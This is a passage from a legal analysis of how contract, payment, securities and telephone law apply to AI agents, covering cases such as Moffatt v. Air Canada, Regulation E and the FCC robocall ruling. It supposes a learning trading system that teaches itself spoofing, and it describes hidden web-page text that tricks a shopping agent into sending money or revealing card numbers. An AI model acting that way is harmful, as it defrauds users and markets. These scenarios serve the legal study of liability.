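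The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The programmer's knowledge was therefore a fair guide to why the program had made an offer. That knowledge is a less reliable guide when a shop's sales agent runs on another company's language model. The model's developers may never have heard of the shop, and the shop's staff may have written only a few lines of instructions. A court could still ask what the people running the agent learned before the sale and whether they let it continue. But if only actual knowledge counted, a shop would gain by not monitoring its agent. Asking what a reasonable operator would have known reduces that advantage.

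### A chatbot's promise

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the company's own software made the mistake. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a death in the family, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Riedl and Desai describe the chatbot as having authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

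British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by a careless false statement, rather than breach of contract. The airline was responsible for the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the tribunal did not need a special definition of an electronic agent to hold the company responsible, so judges might have achieved some of what the 1999 act did without it. The passenger also had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. This was easy enough because the discount was plausible, but it would have been much harder if the chatbot had promised free flights for life.

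### The UNCITRAL model law and unexpected orders

Countries may choose to enact the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, adopted in July 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". This is clearer than the American reference to operating or programming. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors that help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The woman would very likely be the person who ordered the cartridges, and she could not deny that the order was hers solely because the result was unexpected.

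Article 8, which is optional, might still release her. Under it, the shop could not rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew or should have known that she did not expect it. On the first condition, the shop would argue that everybody knows AI agents make mistakes, so a user should expect an inflated order. She would answer that the article concerns this order, not errors in general. On the second, she would need to point to something the shop should have noticed, such as her earlier orders.

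Article 8 is more generous to the mistaken party than the law in *Quoine*, because that party does not have to show that the other side behaved unconscionably. The mistaken party could hardly have expected a price 250 times the market rate, and a reasonable trader who saw it would have suspected an error. But nobody at B2C2 was watching, and article 8 does not specify whose knowledge counts when a program accepts the deal. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule for determining state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but left the question to judges because countries' existing rules vary so much.

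The model law also has a catch-all clause, article 10, under which a party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. This has the opposite effect to Michigan's clause on a driver's physical acts, because it keeps the duty in place and leaves the party to work out how to perform it.

The American Uniform Law Commission's published plans show no comparable project on AI agents. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists projects on deed fraud, pets in divorce cases and fraudulent payments, among others. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) describes the acts that commissioners approved or debated in July 2026, none of which is about AI agents. The closest subject in the commission's *Study Committees* is state governments'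 use of AI.

One possible justification is that the old act still works. Stanford Law School's research project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the hypothesis that the 1999 act and E-SIGN can directly address many of the problems with AI agents. That is convincing for contract formation, but the cartridge example suggests that section 10 needs attention. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025, according to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026). Their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is a working draft of terms that companies could use with each other.

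### Disclosures with no human reader

Section 14 leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary law, including the rules against unfair terms. When applying those rules, a court often asks whether the customer had a real chance to read the term. If an AI agent accepted the contract, the seller can argue that the agent processed every word, which most human customers don't do, even though the customer may not have known the term existed.

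In an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argues that disclosure duties in European consumer law assume a person will evaluate the information. He says this assumption fails when an agent makes the purchase. He also warns that hidden instructions in a web page could trick an agent into buying something its user did not want.

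An American disclosure rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a state law requires lenders to tell consumers the interest rate in writing before they borrow. Under E-SIGN, an electronic notice satisfies that law only if the consumer has first received a "clear and conspicuous" statement of certain rights, including any right to a paper copy, and has agreed to electronic records. The consumer must give or confirm that consent electronically, in a way that reasonably demonstrates that "the consumer can access" information in the form the lender will use. If a woman asks her AI agent to arrange a loan, the agent could open a test document, click to consent, receive the notice of the interest rate and accept the loan.

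If the agent's click counts as the borrower's, the lender has complied even though she has not seen the rate. The 1999 act would support the lender's claim that it delivered the notice, because an electronic record can count as received even if no individual knows it has arrived. The disclosure duty would then fail in practice, because the lender could meet it without informing anybody.

The agent's click is probably not enough, because software that can open a file does not demonstrate that the consumer can. If so, the lender would have failed to give the notice in writing and could face a penalty under the state law. But E-SIGN does not let a court refuse to enforce the loan solely because this form of consent is missing. A cautious lender would refuse to deal with agents until a human had clicked, so the rule would block automated borrowing by default.

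Busch's argument is weaker if the agent uses the information well. Few people compare the terms of twenty loans, but an agent could do so in seconds, so disclosure might influence more decisions than it does now. The agent would have to compare the loans for the user's benefit, not for a deployer who earns a commission from one lender. The effect of disclosure also depends on what the agent reads. Bold type makes a warning conspicuous to a person but may have no special effect on software, which can also read text that a person cannot see.

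A legislature could require lenders to publish the rate in a standard form that software can read, and require the agent to show its user the rate and total cost before accepting. The user would then see the terms that matter most without reading the whole contract. But every required approval removes some of the benefit of using an agent, so the rule would make more sense for loans than for small purchases such as printer cartridges.

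## Payments, trading and financial advice

Under contract law, a user may be bound by an order that her AI agent got wrong, but under payment law she sometimes gets the money back anyway. This depends on who started the payment, and the drafters of the payment rules expected that to be a human. Financial manipulation offences are also written for a human who forms an intention, and licensing rules for one who sits an examination. In trading, however, American regulators already have a rule that works without identifying who placed the order.

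### Regulation E and an agent that overspends

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what American consumers lose when somebody takes money from their accounts without permission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's briefing, puts the usual limit at up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers, if the consumer gives the bank adequate notice. A separate law covers credit cards, typically with a $50 limit.

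The limit applies only to unauthorized transfers. The official text, published by the federal government's printing office (GPO, 2014), defines these as transfers "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the access device, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access" to the account, so the term can cover a password or a saved card number.

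Suppose the woman who wanted ten printer cartridges had given her shopping agent her debit card details, and it bought 100. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary, covers the nearest human case. If a consumer gives her card to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave, she is "fully liable" for the transfers until she tells the bank to stop them.

Her lawyer might reply that software is not a family member. According to Lexaris, a legal-monitoring service, the regulation defines a "person" as a natural person or an organization. On that argument, she never gave her card to a person, so the exclusion does not apply. But the main definition of an unauthorized transfer also uses the word "person". If the agent is not a person, then no person other than the consumer started the transfer, so it was not unauthorized. If the company that runs the agent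 counts as the person who started it, the bank will answer that she gave that company her card. She probably loses on either reading, and the bank could add that she received the cartridges.

The exclusion makes sense for a human helper because the consumer, unlike the bank, can judge whether her brother is careful with money. She knows much less about how an agent will behave. The deployer is better placed to prevent the error, but Regulation E generally does not require it to refund her unless it issues its own means of access to her account. The mistaken payment is therefore lawful, and nobody has to return the money.

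Lawyers for the industry disagree about how well this protects banks. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats disputes between users and their banks as largely settled in the banks' favour, and expects the harder disputes to be between users and the platforms that make payments for them. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agents.

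Goodwin's reading is better when an agent overspends, but Lande's concern is reasonable when the evidence is poor. The 1978 act requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorized. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. If a customer denies ever connecting an agent to her account, the bank may have to refund her because it cannot prove that she did.

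### Tricked agents and stolen card details

A malicious web page can cause the same loss in two ways, and Regulation E treats them differently. In one, hidden text on the page tells the agent to send $2,000 to a fraudster's account, and the agent does so. The consumer gave the agent her card details, so the exclusion probably applies, as it would if a relative with her card had fallen for a scam. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if somebody obtained the access device from the consumer "through fraud or robbery", but this fraudster obtained only the money.

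The consumer could argue that whoever wrote the hidden text started the transfer and used her agent as a tool, much as a thief might use her computer after taking control of it. That argument is stronger if the page completely overrode her instructions than if it advertised a fake product that the agent chose to buy. A bank would answer that the agent was still using access she had given it.

In the other version, the page gets the agent to reveal her card number, and the fraudster uses it himself. He is clearly a person other than the consumer, he has no authority, and she never gave him the card. The regulation protects her, as it would if he stole the number from the deployer's servers. Her refund therefore depends on which technique the fraudster used, although she could do no more to prevent one than the other.

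A customer can avoid further losses from an unreliable agent by telling her bank that the agent may no longer make transfers. The bank then bears the loss from any transfer the agent makes after that. But if the agent logs in with her password, its payments may look exactly like hers, so a cautious bank would cancel the card or reset the password instead of trying to block only the agent.

### Europe requires the payer to take part

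European law makes it harder for an agent to make a payment. *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) requires "strong customer authentication" when a payer uses an account online or starts an electronic payment. The payer must supply at least two independent elements from among something they know (such as a password), something they possess (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

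Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* notes that an agent has no fingerprint. In practice, an agent can use a password more easily, but the European Union's technical standards (2018) describe knowledge as something "only the user knows", which is no longer true of a password shared with an agent. Sharing it may also leave the user without a refund for unauthorized payments. According to the law firm Ashurst, customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe if they want such refunds, and their contracts with banks often forbid sharing them.

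The European rule blocks a payment until a human approves it or an exemption applies. The woman with the cartridges could have refused the charge if her phone had shown $2,000 when she expected $200. This protection would weaken if her agent bought something every hour and she got used to approving purchases without looking.

Companies have looked for a way to avoid the requirement by treating agent purchases as merchant-initiated payments, such as a subscription that a seller charges each month. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that this will not work for ordinary agent purchases under the EU's planned payment regulation. If a customer tells an agent to buy something, the customer has triggered the payment, not the merchant. The draft regulation also requires the payer to give a mandate to the merchant, whereas a user normally gives it to the agent. A standing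 mandate to one shop would still qualify, but that is little use to an agent that compares hundreds of shops.

The Council of the EU adopted its position on the new rules by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but the rules are not yet law. Until they are, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the 2015 directive and its technical standards continue to govern payments made by agents, and no special regime applies to such payments.

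### Regulators on payments by agents

In July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an executive director of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published *The Mills Review* of AI in consumer finance. The review found that the payments rulebook "was written with a human approver" in mind (Mills, 2026). British open banking, which lets outside companies use a customer's account data with permission, likewise requires a human to click "approve". An agent that acts days after receiving its instructions does not fit that process. Britain also has no register of agent operators, so a bank that receives an agent's request cannot tell it from an impersonator's.

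Mills thinks a bank that cannot tell who will bear a loss caused by somebody else's agent will probably insist on its own human confirmation at every step. Unclear liability can therefore block payments even where no statute forbids them. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) identifies the missing element as a legally recognised way to delegate payment authority to an agent.

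Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech shortly before the review that having a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic. Payment volumes support her view. Mills reports that the payment company Alipay processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026. If a human took five seconds to approve each one, approvals for that week would take about 167,000 hours.

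Pinsent Masons suggests a two-stage test instead. A court or bank would first determine what the user authorized, such as spending up to £100 a month, and then whether each purchase stayed within those limits. The deployer could bear some responsibility for purchases that did not. The agent would authenticate with a digital token valid only for a fixed time and purpose. Together, the test and the token would repair both the approval rule and the refund rule. A token without a new refund rule would let the payment through but leave it unclear who pays for a mistake.

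British law has another gap when fraudsters deceive an agent. Banks must reimburse many customers who are tricked into sending money, and Freshfields (2026) says the sending and receiving institutions split the cost equally, up to £85,000. Pinsent Masons thinks this scheme will need to be extended to agents manipulated by hidden instructions. Freshfields warns that this could expose banks to large losses, because agents can approve payments so quickly. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, argues that regulation has not yet caught up with this kind of fraud.

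The FCA has begun work on some of these points. In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In November it issued guidance telling firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and what it is allowed to do. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026), so for now each bank can decide.

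### Manipulation and intent

Payment rules mostly depend on who acted, while rules on market manipulation also depend on why. Spoofing is the clearest example. A trader who wants to buy ten futures contracts cheaply might offer 500 for sale just above the market price. Other traders take this as a sign of heavy selling and lower their own prices. The trader then buys the ten contracts and cancels the offer.

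Congress prohibited spoofing in futures markets in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The intent is essential because honest traders also cancel many orders when prices change. Offering 500 contracts and withdrawing them within a second may be a crime or ordinary trading, depending on what the trader intended when placing the order. Similarly, one of the main provisions of securities law prohibits certain trading done "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell.

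A trader who uses software can still be convicted if a human designed it to deceive. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a trader whose programs placed large orders and withdrew them within milliseconds. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted something that worked like a decoy. The programs' rules supported this testimony, because they cancelled the large orders as soon as anyone began to fill them. Prosecutors did not have to show that the software intended anything.

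Prosecutors had more trouble convicting Jitesh Thakkar, a developer who had written a tool for another trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to spoofing. Thakkar's trial in 2019 ended with a hung jury, and prosecutors dropped the case. To convict a developer whose tool somebody else used for spoofing, prosecutors must prove that the developer knew of the plan and meant to help.

When a system learns from its own trading, there may be no equivalent of Coscia's instructions. Its owner might tell it only to maximise profit. After millions of trades, it could learn that placing and cancelling large orders moves prices in its favour, and so repeat Coscia's pattern without anyone having asked for a decoy.

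To convict the owner of spoofing, prosecutors would need evidence from outside the code that a human intended the orders to be cancelled. For example, the owner may have seen the pattern in test results and released the system because it was profitable, or an employee may have reported it to a manager who told the team to stop looking. Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it, but carelessness is not enough. The Singapore court in *Quoine* also looked at what the programmer had known, but his program was deterministic.

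Civil regulators have an easier task, because American courts generally accept recklessness as enough for securities fraud. An owner who released a profit-seeking system without testing it for a well-known form of manipulation might meet that standard. If the system found a wholly new technique, even recklessness would be hard to prove.

The EU and Britain avoid some of this difficulty in their civil market-abuse rules, which prohibit orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended. A trader may defend an order by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. A regulator can therefore judge a learning system's orders by their likely effect, though it must still identify a person to punish. But the rules can also penalise a firm for a pattern of orders it could not reasonably have foreseen, so they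 are better suited to fines than to prison.

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took another approach in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Some brokers had been letting customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to maintain controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of them, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

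The broker's duty is the same whether an order comes from a human, a simple program or an AI agent, so the broker does not have to find out which. Regulators do not have to prove that anybody meant to send a bad order.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. In the days before 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused an old software switch, which on the eighth server still activated a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. When the market opened, that server began sending orders to fill 212 customer requests and continued after filling them, because the old function no longer kept count.

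In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. Its staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. The SEC's order of October 2013 found that Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

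The SEC could bring this case without deciding whether the technician, the programmers or the server had "placed" the orders. A manipulation case would have failed, because Knight plainly did not want to trade at a ruinous loss. The same reasoning would apply if an AI agent had sent the orders. A comparable limit on a shopping agent's card would have stopped the purchase of 100 cartridges, and nobody would have had to decide whose mistake it was.

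But the rule was already in force when Knight failed, so the duty did not ensure that the firm complied. The penalty was less than three per cent of the loss, so the loss must have given other brokers a far stronger reason to connect their limits. If customers instead of the broker bore the losses from an AI agent's errors, the broker would not have the same incentive, and the size of the penalty would matter more.

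Preset limits are also poor at detecting manipulation. The learning system's decoy orders could each be within its credit limit and close to the market price. Brokers are also expected to review trading afterwards for suspicious patterns, but if the system placed its decoys through one broker and its real purchases through another, each broker would see only half of the scheme.

### Examinations for people and duties for firms

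To sell securities through an American broker, a person must ordinarily register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, and pass examinations. General securities representatives must pass an introductory test and the Series 7. Applicants also supply fingerprints and disclose their criminal and disciplinary history. FINRA can later suspend them or bar them from the industry.

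A language model could probably pass the Series 7 exam, but that would meet only the rule's knowledge requirement. A model has no fingerprints or criminal history to check, and barring one copy would not stop a firm from starting another. The other purposes of registration require a human or a company with something to lose.

Since January 2017, FINRA has required employees of its member firms to register as securities traders and pass the Series 57 exam if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying certain trading algorithms, or if they supervise that work day to day. The rule extends a trader's exam to people who build the algorithms, so knowledge of market rules is still tested when no human chooses the individual orders. It fits less well when a firm buys a general-purpose model, because the people who trained the model do not work for a FINRA member and may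 never have thought about securities law.

The rules on investment advice depend less on the individual. A company can register as an adviser and owe its clients duties of care and loyalty, as American automated advice services already do. If its software recommends an unsuitable fund, the client can bring a complaint against the company without proving that any employee chose the fund.

American regulators have mostly applied these existing duties to AI. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the user's intended authority, or take so many steps that a firm could not easily reconstruct them. It suggested that firms track agents' actions, restrict what they can do and decide where a human should intervene. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive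 technology. Its examination priorities for the following fiscal year included checking whether firms adequately supervised their use of AI.

The FCA has also kept responsibility with regulated firms. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) said British banks were ahead of European rivals in testing agents for customers. According to Albu, the FCA's November 2026 guidance holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built or bought the AI system. Britain's senior managers regime assigns areas of a firm's business to named individuals in advance, so the regulator knows whom to question even if nobody approved a particular action. No firm that responded to Mills wanted to change that model. A week later, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported that the FCA had outlined good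 and poor practice and said agents need clear limits.

PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, similarly called on banks in October to increase their oversight of agents. None of this guidance depends on a precise definition of an agent, and a bank that supervised a spreadsheet poorly would be in breach for much the same reasons.

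### Agents without a regulated firm

Duties on a gatekeeper, meaning a firm that controls access to a market or payment system, work well when an agent has to go through that firm. The Uniform Act's registration requirement for cars relies on the same idea. Gatekeeper duties are also easier to enforce than a duty on whoever "placed" an order, because the gatekeeper has a licence, an address and money.

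An agent that controls its own cryptocurrency wallet can trade on a decentralised exchange, where software matches or prices the trades and no broker checks the order. The market access rule then applies to no one. Fraud and manipulation laws may still apply to the person behind the wallet, but investigators have to identify that person and prove what they knew, neither of which is necessary to enforce the broker's duty.

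Regulators may be able to act when the money returns to an ordinary bank. In its guidance, the FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. Refusing these payments can make it harder for the owner to spend the profits, but it does not undo the trade or compensate the people who lost money on the other side.

Investment advice can go unchecked even when a broker checks the resulting trade. For example, an investor might ask a general-purpose chatbot how to invest her pension savings, then have an AI agent place the orders through her brokerage account. The broker would check that the orders were within her limits, but if she had not asked it for a recommendation, it would usually have no duty to assess whether they suited her. The company behind the chatbot may not be a registered adviser.

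Mills's consumer research found that about 26 per cent of people trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice, while few understood that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. The FCA's answer so far is that a company needs authorisation if its product carries out a regulated activity, such as giving financial advice or arranging credit, even if the company calls itself a technology provider.

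That test requires someone to decide when a conversation becomes advice, and whether the developer, the deployer or the user is carrying on the activity, which are questions the gatekeeper's duty did not raise. A narrow definition leaves the investor without a regulated firm to complain to, while a broad one could require a licence for a chatbot that explains compound interest. Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models outside its rules within three to six months of July 2026, and then decide whether to issue guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave the boundary unchanged.

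## Calls, messages and recorded conversations

A broker must check an order whether a human or a machine placed it. Under the law on telephone calls, however, a company's duties can depend on whether a person is speaking, whether the listener knows, and who else can hear.

Suppose a carpet-cleaning company in Sacramento licenses an AI agent from a software vendor. The agent calls a customer on her mobile phone, reschedules her appointment and offers her stain protection for another $60. During the call, the vendor's servers turn her speech into text, compose the replies and store a recording.

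### AI voices under a 1991 statute

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits most calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Congress defined neither term. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the act, ruled that the words cover current AI voices. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that these voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them".

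The agency in effect amended the telephone act by interpretation, extending an old provision to a new machine without changing the text. The process took eleven weeks from the first public inquiry, and no commenter opposed the result. The act was easier to extend than the federal brake standard because its main requirement is that a company obtain consent, which does not require a physical body.

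A business might still argue that Congress did not have AI agents in mind. For calls to home lines, the act prohibits using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", which a two-sided conversation arguably does not do. That argument does little for the carpet cleaner, because the provision on mobile phones lacks those words. The FCC also refused any exception for technology that purports to be the equivalent of a live agent. It relied on its earlier ruling about soundboards, systems on which a human operator answers the listener by playing recorded clips. If the act covers those calls, the case for covering calls with no human operator is stronger.

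### Consent to the appointment and to the upgrade

The customer gave her mobile number when she booked. The FCC has long treated that as consent to calls about the booking, so the agent can probably call her to change the day. But under the FCC's rules, an artificial-voice call that includes or introduces an advertisement needs prior written consent. If the agent also offers her stain protection for $60 without that consent, the whole call can be unlawful, including the part about rescheduling. She could sue for at least $500, and a court could triple that if the violation was wilful.

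At the start of the call, the agent must identify the business responsible for it, and because it is selling something, it must also offer the person it calls a way to stop further calls. It does not have to disclose that it is a machine. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024) proposed to define an "AI-generated call" and require callers to disclose the technology at the start of each one. The definition left out systems that answer incoming calls, since the act covers only calls that a business makes. The FCC also asked whether it needed a definition at all, since the words "artificial or prerecorded voice" already applied. It appears not to have adopted a final rule.

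More recently the agency has worked on how people withdraw consent. An existing rule would make a company treat "stop" in reply to one kind of message as "stop" for all kinds, but the FCC has suspended that requirement until 31 January 2027. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for its meeting of 30 September 2026, would let companies apply the request only to the category of informational call that prompted it. Someone who replied "stop" to a payment reminder could still receive appointment reminders. However, the draft defines an informational call as one without advertising or telemarketing, so the carpet cleaner could not safely rely on it. If the customer says "stop calling me" after the sales pitch, the company has to guess whether it may ring her about Thursday. The draft would also let a company name one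 exclusive method for withdrawing consent, so an agent might be entitled to send her to a web page even if it understood her request.

### Courts may disagree with the FCC

The 2024 ruling is less secure than when the FCC issued it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025) concerned advertisements that a healthcare company faxed in 2009 and 2010. While a chiropractic practice was suing over them, the FCC ruled in another matter that the act does not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge considered himself bound by that ruling, which left the practice with claims over twelve faxes, worth $6,000 in damages. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he was not bound and that trial judges must interpret the act themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

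This may change little for AI voices. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that companies still need consent, and the ordinary meaning of "artificial" supports that view. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, described an AI-generated voice as artificial, though in a case about text messages.

The written-consent rule is more open to challenge, since the act requires only "prior express consent". In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that oral consent is enough even for sales calls (Holland & Knight (2026)). The facts were close to the carpet cleaner's. A customer had given the pest-control company his mobile number, and it used prerecorded calls to arrange inspections for renewing his plan. A month later a federal judge in Maryland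 followed the same approach and decertified a class of people who had received renewal calls about a dental savings plan (Sidley, *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright* (2026)). Neither decision binds a court in California, so for now the carpet cleaner should get a signature, even though a competitor in Houston doesn't need one.

The Ninth Circuit narrowed the act in another way. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, decided in January 2026, the recipient of a text message had to press a button to play the video in it. The court held that the act regulates how a caller makes or initiates a call, not every recording that accompanies one (Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026)). Backman and Taub (2026), in *You Had Me at Hello–Not at Playback*, take this to mean that the restriction applies only when a call begins with the artificial voice. If so, the carpet cleaner could pay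 someone to say hello and pass the customer to the agent, and the consent rule would not apply. A judge could avoid that result by pointing out that the recipient in *Howard* chose to play the video, whereas the customer would not have chosen the agent. The FCC's soundboard ruling would also count against the company, but courts now owe that ruling only respect.

The answer may change again if the agent sends its offer by text. The Ninth Circuit treated the message in *Howard* as a call. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* reports that the Seventh Circuit took the opposite view for private claims under the act's do-not-call provisions.

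### The vendor or the company as caller

The act applies to whoever "makes" or "initiates" a call. The vendor's software dials the number and speaks, while the carpet cleaner decides whom to call and what to sell. Under a 2015 FCC test, quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025), a party makes a call if it takes the steps needed to physically place the call, or is so involved that the law should treat it as the caller. Both companies could meet that test. But the test is another agency interpretation, and defendants will probably contest it after *McLaughlin*, according to the same article.

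In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary. Two companies that the League of Women Voters sued over the calls said they had not initiated them. The judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2025, the National Law Review reports, so a firm that only supplies the calling service cannot count on having such a claim dismissed early.

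The FCC can also lift the consent duty for particular callers. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked it to let political organisations use artificial voices on calls to mobile phones without consent. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports the group's argument that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, and the opposing view that it would weaken a major deterrent to deceptive calls. The petition was still pending on 20 October 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). This waiver would exempt the sort of call that prompted much of the concern about AI voices. Commercial callers, such as the carpet cleaner promoting stain protection, would still need consent.

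### Must the agent admit that it is a machine?

Federal law does not yet require the agent to identify itself as AI, so any duty to do so depends on state law. The main statutes differ most in what triggers that duty.

| Statute | Who is covered | What triggers disclosure | Exceptions | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Anyone who uses a bot online to communicate with a person in California | Intent to mislead the person about the bot's identity and deceive them about the content, to promote a sale or influence a vote | Hosting services and online platforms; a clear disclosure avoids liability | Public prosecutors, through unfair-competition law |
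| California SB 243, 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable user would think the chatbot was human; extra reminders for known minors | Bots used only for customer service or business operations, some game characters and voice assistants | Injured users, who can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual loss if greater |
| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | Businesses using generative AI in consumer transactions; licensed professions | The consumer clearly asks; professionals must disclose unprompted in high-risk interactions | Safe harbour if the AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout | State consumer protection division |
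| Maine, 2025 | Anyone using a chatbot or similar technology in trade with a consumer | A reasonable consumer might think they were dealing with a human | None listed | Attorney general, and some consumers who lose money, under the unfair trade practices act |

Neither Californian statute covers the carpet cleaner's agent. The 2018 law applies to automated accounts on websites and applications, so it doesn't cover telephone calls, however convincing the voice. SB 243 applies to software that can sustain a relationship with its user, and a call to reschedule a carpet cleaning doesn't involve one.

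If the same company calls a customer in Portland, Maine, the agent has to disclose that it is not human, because Maine's definition of a chatbot includes spoken conversation and a good synthetic voice could fool a reasonable listener. If it calls a customer in Salt Lake City who never asks, it doesn't have to disclose this. The Utah rule is easy to follow but protects only people who are already suspicious. The Maine rule doesn't require disclosure if nobody would mistake the voice for a person's. Maine also puts the duty on the business that uses the technology, so a court doesn't have to decide who was speaking.

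An older California telephone rule assumes that a person will introduce any recorded message. Before an automatic dialling device plays a prerecorded message, someone speaking in an "unrecorded, natural voice" must name the business and ask whether the person called is willing to hear it. Since 2025 the speaker must also say whether the message uses an artificial voice. The rule does not cover devices used solely to reach existing customers, so it probably does not apply to the carpet cleaner. It may not cover agents at all, since they compose their speech during the call.

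The rule could backfire for cold calls, because a company that obeyed it would have a human open the conversation. On Backman and Taub's reading of *Howard*, a human opening takes the call outside the federal consent rule, so the customer would hear an announcement but might lose the right not to receive the call.

### A tool of the business or a third party listening

Federal wiretap law generally allows recording if one party to a conversation consents, as do Maine and Utah. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 usually requires everyone's consent. Section 631 forbids an outsider to learn the contents of a communication in transit without the agreement of all parties, and penalises anyone who helps. It does not cover a party listening to its own call. The carpet cleaner is plainly a party, so the dispute is about whether the vendor, whose servers process every word, is an outsider.

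Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether a vendor that records visitors' activity on a website is a third party. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge compared the vendor to a tape recorder in the site owner's hands. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge held that a vendor is a third party if it is capable of using what it learns for its own purposes, whether or not it does so.

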